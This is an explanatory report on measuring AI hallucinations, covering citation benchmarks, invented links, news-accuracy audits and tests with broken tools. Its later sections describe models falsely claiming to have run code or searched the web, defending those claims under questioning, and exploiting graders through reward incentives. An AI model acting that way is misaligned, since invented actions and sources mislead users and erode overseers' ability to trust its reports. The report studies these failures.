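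A model can also merge two sources. Suppose one medical guideline recommends 10 mg of a drug a day for adults, and another recommends a two-week course for children. The model might then recommend 10 mg a day for two weeks, a treatment that appears in neither guideline.

When a page lacks a detail, the model may supply one from memory. In one test example, the model claimed that SimpleQA's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA. The paper is real and relevant, but it says the answers should not change over time, so the model probably added the detail itself.

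Finally, a model may draw a conclusion from a search excerpt without opening the page. SAFE, an older automated fact-checker that receives only excerpts, rejected a true claim about particle physics this way. The full text of the cited article supported the claim, but the excerpts described the article in general terms.

It is unclear how common each of these errors is, because the test records only whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim.

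### How HalluHard works

*HalluHard*, published in February 2026, has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from little-known papers with 5–30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. Every non-programming question comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

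A judging system built on GPT-5 mini extracts claims that come with a citation and searches for each cited source, in up to five rounds. It can open web pages and PDFs, from which it selects the most relevant passages. It then decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. The claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails:

hallucination rate = hallucinated claims / extracted claims that could be checked

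To save money, the researchers used 100 of the opening questions in each of the three cited fields and sampled up to five claims per answer, or at most 1,500 claims per field. Sampling the same number from each answer also makes it harder for a model to improve its score by writing less.

Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checks them for software packages, installation commands and functions that don't exist. For example, a model might call read_jsonl, a function that the data library pandas doesn't have. The judge counts the whole answer as a hallucination if it contains one such error.

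| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, search off → on | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

The average hallucination rates are based on individual claims in three fields and on whole answers in programming. Excluding programming, the average fell with search from 71.5% to 30.6% for Opus 4.5 and from 60.9% to 45.7% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

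Two of the rates rose slightly with search, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance. Even so, search surprisingly did not help GPT-5.2 Thinking with law, possibly because the instructions asked for exact page references to legal sources, which a web page about a case may not give.

Without search, average hallucination rates for other models ranged from 58.8% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning off to 85.1% for the small GPT-5-nano. Larger and newer models generally did better. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 61.9%, but the researchers could not test it with search because their judge could not open the links it returned.

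### Real sources that do not support the claim

For the research questions, the researchers also reported reference failures and content-grounding errors separately. A reference failure is a citation to a source that does not exist or that the judge cannot identify from the details given. A content-grounding error is a citation to a real source that does not support the claim.

The published content-grounding rates include most of the reference failures, since a source that doesn't exist can't support a claim. The last column below subtracts the reference failures from the overall hallucination rate to remove this overlap.

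| Model | Reference failures | Content-grounding failures, as published | Correct reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, search off | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, search on | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search off | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search on | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |

Search eliminated more than three quarters of both models' reference failures, but it barely changed the share of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims that cited a real source that didn't support them. A reader who only checks that the sources exist would miss nearly all of the remaining errors.

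The model got somewhat better at matching claims to sources. Among claims with a correct reference, the unsupported share fell from 66% to 49%, and for Opus 4.5 it fell from 74% to 24%.

Differences in the sources probably explain part of Opus 4.5's lead. The models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and many research papers are mainly available as PDFs. According to *HalluHard*, GPT models cited research papers more often, while Claude models relied more on encyclopedic sources, which are easier to open. Opus 4.5 may therefore have done better because it chose pages it could read, not because it read more carefully. For a researcher who needs the original paper, an encyclopedia entry could be less useful even if it supports the claim.

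Many of these errors may therefore occur because the model didn't read a source at all. The researchers suggest that paper titles and function names are repeated all over the web, while the details of a paper's argument or a function's behavior usually appear only in the full text. A model can therefore identify the right paper but have to guess what it says.

### Longer conversations, more reasoning and obscure subjects

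In the three cited fields, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. A model's input includes its earlier answers, and some models repeated their mistakes. GPT-5.2 without reasoning reused 20% of the incorrect references from its first answers, compared with 4% for Opus 4.5. Since most incorrect references did not recur, repetition may explain only part of the rise. The follow-up questions may also have been more specific and so harder to answer. In programming, the rate fell because users' requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing a particular function.

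Reasoning lowered hallucination rates in some models but not others. On legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. DeepSeek's reasoning model averaged 76.8% across the four fields, compared with 75.8% for its non-reasoning model.

The researchers note that models wrote more detailed answers at higher effort, which gives them more chances to make errors. GPT-5.2 cited 920 different sources at high effort, up from 647 with reasoning off. But making more claims does not by itself raise the error rate per claim.

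In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, *HalluHard* compared obscure subjects with invented ones. Some questions were about real papers with fewer than 50 citations or real works by little-known artists, including one about the dimensions of a painting by Abir Karmakar. Others used the same wording for papers and artworks that did not exist. Models were more likely to hallucinate about the obscure subjects than the invented ones, on which they abstained more often.

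The researchers suggest that a model's training text may have contained enough about an obscure title to prompt a guess, but nothing that matches an invented one. A search excerpt might also prompt a guess by giving the model just enough information to fill in the rest, though the experiment did not test this.

### Why these rates are far higher than OpenAI's

OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking made errors in 1.1% to 3.7% of its claims without browsing, depending on the set of questions. The same model averaged 64.8% in *HalluHard*, also without search. Nearly all of that gap must come from differences between the tests.

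OpenAI's grader looked for false claims. The *HalluHard* judge also counts a true claim as a hallucination if the citation has an error, such as a wrong year or page number, or if the source doesn't support every part of the claim. It does not count abstentions or claims it cannot check because a page is inaccessible.

In one case, the judge rejected a reference because it gave an article's pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645. In another, an answer cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for advice on helping struggling students and added sample questions for physics lessons. The judge rejected the claim because the questions were not in the book, although they reasonably applied its ideas. The human checkers accepted both.

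These disagreements were not common enough to explain the high rates. Two graduate students labeled more than 120 claims from ten research answers. The judge agreed with their shared verdicts on 97% of the references and on 88% of the decisions about whether the source supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of those support decisions. If the judge disagreed as often on all the research questions, and every disagreement were a false alarm, Opus 4.5 with search would still have a hallucination rate of about 17%. The judge also made mistakes in the model's favor, such as accepting the claim about the "Fish-Fri" decision.

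The questions also affect the hallucination rate. Those in LongFact, one of the sets OpenAI used, cover subjects that are well documented on the web. *HalluHard* includes, by design, obscure papers and long legal and medical documents, and two thirds of the answers come later in a conversation. Its judge also checks only claims with citations, so easy background statements the model leaves uncited do not lower the rate.

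A hallucination rate of 30% in this test therefore means that a reader who followed Opus 4.5's citations would often find a missing source or one that did not fully support the claim. It does not mean that 30% of what the model wrote was false. A lawyer preparing a court filing needs the citation to be right, but someone with a casual question may care only whether the answer is true.

### Summarizing a supplied article

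Some tests give the model a document, so it doesn't have to find or choose a page. Vectara, which sells hallucination-detection software, ranks models on how faithfully they summarize articles. It instructs them to use only the information in the article and not to draw inferences. A separate detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is the share of whole summaries that fail, excluding articles the model declines to summarize.

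Early results suggested that reasoning models are less faithful to the source text. Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* reports a hallucination rate of 14.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3. But reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because reasoning models from OpenAI and Google had the lowest rates in the same test, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek hallucinates more than other AI models*.

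Vectara concluded that reasoning was probably not the main cause of R1's errors. According to *Why does DeepSeek R1 hallucinate so much*, Plushcap's summary of the analysis, R1 tended to "overhelp" by adding correct facts that the article did not contain. These benign additions made up 71.7% of R1's hallucinations. If that share holds across the whole test, only about 4% of R1's summaries contained a more serious hallucination. That is close to V3's total rate, although some of V3's hallucinations may have been benign too.

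A fact that a model adds to a summary can cause problems even when it is correct. If a model summarizes a contract and adds a correct statement about the law, a reader may think the contract contains it. The reader also cannot check the statement against the contract, and the next statement the model adds may be wrong.

In late 2025, Vectara introduced a harder version of the test with over 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Roughly half are complex texts such as technical manuals. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. The small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Rates were higher for longer and more complex articles.

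Reasoning models again seem to do worse in these results, but the models compared differ in many other ways. Reasoning models may also be more likely to add inferences, which the instructions forbid. Longer summaries are more likely to fail because the rate counts whole summaries rather than individual claims. *HalluHard* objects more broadly that tests of this kind partly measure how well a model follows the instruction to use only the text.

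The results also depend on how well the judge detects hallucinations. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes FaithJudge, a newer method from Vectara. People first mark the hallucinations in other models' responses to a source. A language model then reads these marked responses before it judges a new response to the same source. The method covers question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries.

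The researchers tested FaithJudge on FaithBench, a difficult set of summaries by ten language models in which people had marked the hallucinations. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), FaithJudge agreed with the human labels much more often than did detectors like the one behind the original leaderboard or judges without such examples. However, Vectara found that language models acting as judges often miss benign hallucinations, the kind R1 produced most, which would make a model like R1 look more faithful than it is.

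### Answering from a supplied document

FACTS Grounding, a test from Google, gives a model a document and a request, such as to find a fact or compare two concepts. The model must write a long answer that is comprehensive and fully supported by the document (Google DeepMind, 2024). In the original version, three models from different companies judged the answers, to reduce the risk that a judge would favor its own company's models.

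In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues published scores for a second version, which has improved judges. Each score is the share of answers that pass, with a margin of error of about 2–3 points.

| Model | FACTS Grounding score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% |
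| o3 | 36.2% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% |

o3 and o4-mini scored well below GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering. Someone who looked only at OpenAI's models from early 2025 would conclude that reasoning makes models worse at staying with a document. But GPT-5's reasoning models scored far higher than GPT-4.1, and then GPT-5.1 lost nearly 20 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, had the highest score.

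An answer can fail because it contains unsupported material or because it does not do what the user asked, so o3's score means that at most 64% of its answers contained unsupported material. The score also counts whole answers, so it looks worse than the share of unsupported claims would.

A model that searches well may still score poorly when it answers from a supplied document. o3 and Claude 4.5 Opus did about equally well on the search test from the same set of benchmarks, but Claude scored 26 points higher with a supplied document. A model searching for a short answer has to extract one fact, while every sentence of a long answer has to stay within the source.

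Models that know more might be more likely to add facts that aren't in the document. In the benchmark's test of recall, o3 answered nearly twice as many questions correctly as Claude 4.5 Opus, which fits this idea. But Gemini 2.5 Pro recalled even more than o3 and still had the best score for staying with the document. The extra facts may come from what a model already knows, but developers can apparently train it to leave them out.

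The University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* tested 37 models for factual errors and departures from the supplied text. GPT-5's reasoning mode ranked first overall, which is further evidence that a reasoning model can do well, but the combined ranking does not show how much of that result came from staying faithful to the text.

All these scores predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4. In *HalluWorld*, which also gives models the relevant information, turning on reasoning barely changed newer models' hallucination rates overall. The low scores of o3 and o4-mini therefore probably reflect how OpenAI trained those two models more than any general effect of reasoning.

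## False and fabricated citations

In a 2026 study of ten commercial models and research agents with web search, 3–13% of the links in their answers appeared never to have existed. Other links were dead, led to a page the claim did not come from, or led to a copy of the original source.

### How a citation gets into an answer

A product's software can attach a link automatically. The search tool returns a record of each result, the model marks which result a sentence relies on, and the software copies the address from the record. The model can also write the address itself, the way it writes any other text.

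A model that writes web addresses itself can invent them. For example, when citing Dunmore County's list of past clerks after reading another page on the county's website, a model might add a plausible page name, such as "past-clerks", to the site's real domain and produce an address that never existed. Software that copies addresses from search records cannot make this mistake, although it can attach a dead link or the wrong page.

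Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, suggest that research agents blend addresses in this way, but they could not inspect the products' internal workings to check. In the ordinary conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, most cited links came from search results. About 5% of the links ChatGPT cited were not among its search results, compared with 0.4% for Grok and none for DeepSeek.

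References to books and articles carry a similar risk. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out that a model connected to a bibliographic database can still corrupt citation details while processing the results.

### Four ways a citation can fail

An AI assistant may cite a source that does not exist. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists found invented links that seemed to lead to their own organizations' websites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had removed coverage of controversial topics without explanation.

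A dead link produces the same error message as a fabricated one, but its page once existed. The reader may still be able to check the claim against an archived copy. Even links in accurate citations can stop working over time. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013–2023 have disappeared.

A model can also cite a real source that it didn't get the claim from. According to Rao and colleagues, Wallat and colleagues found in 2024 that for up to 57% of citations in search-assisted answers, the model had answered from memory and then cited a page that seemed to match. The page may well support the claim, and then a reader who checks it will find nothing wrong. If it doesn't, the result is a content-grounding error, the most common citation problem in *HalluHard* once models could search. Amani and colleagues found that the link placed directly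 after a claim supported it only 30–46% of the time, though other links in the same answer supported many of the remaining claims.

Finally, a model may cite a copy instead of the original. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a test of AI search tools by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. In the test, Perplexity Pro cited republished versions of three of ten Texas Tribune articles, even though Perplexity had a partnership with the newspaper. The reader still gets the text, so this mainly harms the publisher, though a copy may lack later corrections.

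### How often products invent links

Rao and colleagues took their first set of answers from DRBench, which has 100 research questions in Chinese and English about finance, science and technology. It also includes stored answers from 23 systems. The researchers analyzed ten systems' answers, which contained about 23,000 links.

The researchers sent a request to each address. If it returned an error or failed to connect, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages. They counted a broken link as invented if the archive had no copy from any date:

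invented links = broken links − broken links with an archived copy

| Model or agent | Links | Broken | Apparently invented | Dead but archived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
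| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Google's research agent averaged 113 links per report, about 15 of them apparently invented. OpenAI's averaged 41, with one or two apparently invented. Most of the OpenAI agent's broken links had archived copies, which suggests that it found real pages through an outdated search index. None of the broken links from the four GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models did, and Rao and colleagues think these models may have written addresses without basing them on search results.

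They also conclude that research agents invent links more often than ordinary models with search, at 10.7% compared with 4.8%. But Google's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links, so the 10.7% mostly reflects its rate. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary models. Two agents that differ this much are weak evidence about research agents in general.

The Wayback Machine misses many pages, so a real page that disappeared before the archive saved it is counted as invented. Rao and colleagues nevertheless describe their rates as lower bounds, partly because they did not count an address as broken if the site blocked automated visitors. Such a site might also block requests for pages that never existed, so some invented links could have been missed. The first error raises the measured rates and the second lowers them, and it is unclear which is larger.

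Amani and colleagues applied the same categories to newer models and everyday conversations, and classified only 1–2% of cited links as invented. Some of these links came from search results. A search engine is unlikely to return a page that never existed, so at least some were probably real pages that the archive had missed.

### Broken links by subject

To compare fields, Rao and colleagues used ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions written by specialists in 32 fields. They collected 168,021 links from three models with search, and 8.2% were broken. The table shows the share of broken links in some fields.

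| Field | All three models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theology | 11.4% | 11.3% | 10.2% | 11.7% |
| Healthcare and medicine | 10.8% | 17.4% | 5.3% | 7.1% |
| Psychology | 10.2% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| History | 8.3% | 6.8% | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| Business | 5.4% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.6% |

These rates are a poor measure of how often models invent links. They include every broken link, and the researchers collected the links from the search tools' records, not from the text of the answers. GPT-5.1's 46 links per question probably include many pages it consulted but did not cite. The differences between fields are more likely due to pages moving or disappearing than to invented links. Medical organizations, for example, frequently update their guidelines and reorganize their websites.

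GPT-5.1's rate also depends on how the researchers treated Reddit links, which made up 18% of its total. Reddit limits automated requests, so the researchers checked some of these links by hand and then counted them all as working. Excluding Reddit links raises GPT-5.1's overall rate from 8.5% to 10.4%.

### References written from memory

A model without search has to write every reference from memory, and older models invented most of them. *OpenScholar* (2024), which introduced a system that answers scientific questions from a library of research papers, found that GPT-4o often cited papers inaccurately or cited ones that did not exist. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'*, reporting on the same project, says that other models invented 78–98% of the titles in their reference lists, with the highest rate in biomedicine.

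In September 2025, *Nature* reported that GPT-5 got 39% of academic citations wrong without internet access. A wrong citation can name a real paper but give the wrong author or year, so not every wrong citation is invented.

Newer models don't always invent fewer citations. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting tasks. The researchers checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases. The share of invented citations fell from GPT-3.5 to early GPT-4o models, then rose significantly, to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, including less familiar ones that take longer to check.

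### Checking links automatically

Testing whether a link works is far easier for a program than judging whether a page supports a claim. Rao and colleagues wrote a short tool called urlhealth that sorts links into four groups: working, dead but archived, probably invented, and unknown. They gave it to three models answering 435 ExpertQA questions so the models could check their links and replace any that failed.

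The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smaller GPT-5 nano benefited less, with 7.5% of its final links still broken. It ran the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already rejected, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds.

The remaining rates are probably somewhat higher than these figures, because the tool could not classify 10–20% of the links. The researchers opened 600 such links from an earlier run in a real browser and found that 11% were dead. If the unclassified links in the corrected answers were similar, the true rates would be roughly 1.5–3%, still a large improvement. But they did not measure whether the replacement pages supported the claims, and a model could replace an invented link with a working but irrelevant one.

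### Checking whole references

A reference to a paper is harder to check because it may have no link, or may give the wrong title or author for a real paper. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems recognize existing faulty references, not how often they produce them. A reference counts as real only if its title, authors, address, venue and year all match a reliable record, allowing for some variation.

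One of their two test sets contains 2,889 real references and 467 fake ones from scholarly manuscripts and records. The rates below are calculated from the published counts.

| Checker | Fake references caught | Real references wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's own system | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 26% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 72% | 47% |

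The other test set has 2,500 fakes that the researchers made by altering real references. On this set, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the fakes and did not reject any of the 3,586 real references. GPTZero caught 72% of both the artificial and the natural fakes, so the researchers argue that the two kinds are similar. But GPT-5.2's false alarm rate was zero on the artificial set and 48% on the natural one, so the real references in the two sets evidently differ in difficulty, and a good score on the artificial set doesn't guarantee good performance in practice.

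The commercial models may have done poorly partly because they did not search. *CiteAudit* reports that the web versions did not reliably search for the reference even when told to, and that users could not see what evidence the models had used.

The value of a warning also depends on how common fake references are. In a list where 7% of the references are fake, more than half of those flagged by CiteAudit's system would be fake. Fake references are much rarer in published papers. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes a study that tried to verify 97.1 million references and identified 4,046 as fabricated, or about one in 24,000. At that rate, a checker that wrongly flags 5% of real references would flag more than a thousand of them for each fabricated one it found.

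Even so, fabricated references are becoming more common in published papers. In the study that Tay describes, 1 in 2,828 papers had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with 1 in 277 in early 2026.

### The Tow Center's test of AI search tools

The Tow Center's researchers tested eight AI search tools with 1,600 queries in February 2025 and published the results in March. They chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and URL. A Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article among the first three results.

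The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. Of Grok 3's 200 responses, 154 cited URLs that led to error pages. DeepSeek attributed excerpts to the wrong source 115 times out of 200. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but used hedged wording only 15 times, and it never declined to answer.

This is good evidence that the tools guessed when they could not find an article, but it isn't a general error rate. Few people use an AI tool to trace a quotation, and the graders could mark an answer wrong for its link alone. The researchers also ran each query only once, and the products have changed a lot since then.

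### The EBU and BBC audit

The EBU and BBC audit, published in October 2025, used more typical questions, such as why Justin Trudeau resigned. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They graded 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45%. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers.

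The figures for factual inaccuracy below are calculated from the published counts and leave out misquotations, which the journalists graded separately.

| Assistant | Significant sourcing problem | Significant factual inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 14% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 15% | 18% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had by far the worst sourcing but the fewest answers with serious factual errors, so the quality of an assistant's citations can be a poor guide to its accuracy. Most of its sourcing problems were missing or misdirected links rather than invented ones. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it credited information to an outlet without a link to confirm it, or with a link to somewhere else. One answer about the Los Angeles fires repeatedly credited CBC News, but none of its five links led to CBC.

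The prompts may have encouraged false attributions. Each question began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have claimed to use those sources without doing so. Users who don't make this request might see fewer false attributions.

Other assistants added sources they had not used. Perplexity's answer about the Gulf of Mexico listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT, including an article about a mumps outbreak. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that only look like research.

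The assistants also refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two studies. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. By the time they published the 2025 results, the default free version of ChatGPT had changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

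### Which of these products were reasoning models

The news audits provide little evidence about reasoning models. In the EBU and BBC audit, ChatGPT was running GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. Gemini was running 2.5 Flash, which can reason before it answers, but the audit does not record whether it did. The audit also does not identify the models behind Copilot and Perplexity. The Tow Center names the products it tested but does not say whether any optional reasoning mode was on.

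The DRBench results are more useful because they identify the models. OpenAI's deep research agent, built on a version of o3, apparently invented 3.5% of its links, a smaller share than the non-reasoning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, invented 4.8% with ordinary search and 13.3% as a research agent. Reasoning alone is unlikely to explain that difference, since both Gemini products used the same model. How a product collects pages and writes its links seems to matter more.

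## Invented results when a tool fails

A model that is expected to search may get no pages because the search tool is missing, returns an error, or finds nothing relevant. The model should then tell the user that it could not look the answer up. When OpenAI disabled the browsing tool in a 2025 test, 61% of o3's responses were deceptive, compared with 11% for its successor, gpt-5-thinking.

OpenAI calls a response deceptive if it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions the model took. The definition doesn't require intent to mislead.

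### From a failed search to a false report

If a model searches for the year Harlan Voss became county clerk and gets an error message, it could try again, report the failure, or answer from memory and say so. It would be worrying if the model instead answered, "The county's website lists Voss as clerk from 1983", without having accessed the website.

An outcome reward can encourage a model to invent results when a tool fails. With or without search, it favors a guess over an admission of failure. It also doesn't depend on how the model describes its evidence, so "From memory, 1987" and "The county's website says 1987" score the same. A grader that favors well-sourced answers may score the second higher. OpenAI acknowledges that models can learn to trick fallible graders in this way, even when their reasoning shows uncertainty.

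A model could also invent results out of habit. If most searches in training succeed, most rewarded answers will describe what a search found, and the model may use the same wording when a search fails.

The problem is older than o3. The Verge's *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* describes a test in which OpenAI researchers asked o1-preview for a brownie recipe with online references. The model's chain of thought included the fact that it could not access web addresses, but its answer didn't tell the user, so a lack of information can't explain the omission.

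A search that works but finds nothing is harder to handle than an error message, because the query may have been poor, the page may not be online, or the thing may not exist. A model can truthfully report that it found no record of Voss, but it can't conclude from the search that Voss was never clerk. OpenAI's tests cover missing and broken tools, so they provide little evidence about this case.

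### Transluce's investigation of o3

In April 2025, the nonprofit research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. The lab found that o3 often claimed to have taken actions it never took and defended those claims when users questioned them.

According to OpenAI, the released o3 can browse the web and run Python code as part of its chain of thought. Transluce tested an early version without those tools. This made the model's claims to have run programs easy to check, because they had to be false.

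Transluce collected more than a thousand conversations. People wrote some of the user messages, and AI "investigator" agents wrote others, adapting their questions to the model's replies. Transluce then looked for recurring behavior with Docent, its software that uses language models to analyze transcripts.

Many of the false claims were about running code. In one conversation, a user asked for a random prime number, and o3 said it had generated one with a program and tested it. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, o3 said it had made a mistake in copying the number, though it had not run any program. In another conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the results into its answer.

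These claims are more misleading than an ordinary wrong number. A user who knows language models are bad at long calculations might check a number the model produced unaided, but has less reason to check one that a program supposedly tested.

Transluce also found that o1 and o3-mini made false claims about running code. These o-series reasoning models did so more often than the non-reasoning models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The difference is evidence that something about the o-series encourages the behavior, but the models also differ in other ways. The investigators were looking for false claims and pressed the models on them, so the conversations don't show how often ordinary users encounter them.

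### Why o3 might defend a false claim

Transluce proposed several explanations, some of which apply to any language model. A model may imitate human text in which the writer actually ran a program, or go along with a user who assumes the model can run one. A model trained with tools may also behave as if it still has them when a tester or developer switches them off.

Other explanations are specific to reasoning models. One is the outcome reward, which gives a model no credit for admitting that it cannot solve a problem. Another is that o-series models lose access to their earlier reasoning, because OpenAI's system removes the chain of thought after the model answers and before the user's next message. If the user then asks how the model got a number, the model has the number and the conversation but not the reasoning that produced it, so it has to reconstruct a plausible explanation, such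 as "I ran a Python script."

The missing reasoning can explain why o3 invented details when questioned, but not why it made the first false claim. It also can't explain the o1-preview case, which happened within a single response, while the reasoning was still available. Even without its earlier reasoning, a model could say that it doesn't know how it reached the answer instead of inventing an explanation.

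Transluce did not test these explanations by training models in different ways. OpenAI later changed the model's reward for admitting failure, and that work provides some evidence that rewards play a role.

### OpenAI's tests with missing tools and images

For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI tested o3 and gpt-5-thinking on tasks they could not complete as asked. One test required browsing, but the browsing tool was broken. Another used CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, with all the images removed. A third consisted of programming tasks chosen to elicit false reports. The table gives the share of responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive.

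| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing tool broken | 61% | 11% |
| Image missing | 87% | 9% |
| Programming | 47% | 17% |

When the images were missing, o3 still usually answered as if it could see them, whereas a person asked to read a value from a missing chart would notice at once.

The programming test included 11 kinds of obstacle, and gpt-5-thinking was less deceptive than o3 on ten of them. It was also more likely to acknowledge that it could not solve the task.

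These percentages measure how often a model misreports what it did, not how often its answer is wrong. A model that correctly recalls a fact but claims to have found it online has misreported its actions. One that says "The search failed, but I think it was 1983" has reported honestly, even if the year is wrong. Because the tests make the tool fail every time, the 61% figure for o3 is not the share of its ordinary searches that ended in a false report.

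### Training on impossible tasks

Between the two models, OpenAI added training on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, and rewarded gpt-5-thinking for honestly admitting that it could not complete them. It chose three situations in which earlier reasoning models had often been deceptive:

- In programming tasks, the model lacked something essential, such as network access or hardware, or the task was too large for it.
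- In tasks that required a tool such as a web browser, OpenAI disabled the tool or made it return error codes.
- In requests with missing information, OpenAI removed something the model needed, such as the image that a question was about.

This reverses the incentive in the Voss example. If an honest report of the broken tool earns 1 and an invented search result earns 0, training makes the honest report more likely. Grading is also easier, because a grader normally has to work out whether a model really found what it describes. OpenAI broke the tool itself, so it knows that any description of search results is false.

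Rewarding a model too freely for admitting failure could teach it to give up on tasks it could complete, or to say that a working tool has failed. The broken-tool and missing-image tests can't detect this, because admitting failure is always the right response in them. A fuller test would mix broken tools with working ones and count both invented results and false reports of failure.

The large improvements are also in the situations OpenAI trained for. On AbstentionBench, the set of unanswerable questions by Kirichenko and colleagues, gpt-5-thinking's abstention recall was 53%, compared with 44% for o3. This 9-point gain is much smaller than the 50-point fall in deceptive responses when the browser was broken, which suggests that learning to admit a tool failure only partly helps a model abstain for other reasons.

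The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this training, because gpt-5-thinking differs from o3 in other ways. Still, the failures OpenAI targeted fell sharply, so the new rewards probably caused much of the change.

### The setback in GPT-5.2

In December 2025, OpenAI compared GPT-5.2 Thinking with GPT-5.1 Thinking on similar tests, and the results were less consistent. It divided the missing-image questions by how strictly the prompt specified the answer's format. A strict prompt might say "Only output an integer".

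| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing tool broken | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Image missing, strict output rules | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Image missing, lenient output rules | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Programming | 17.6% | 25.6% |

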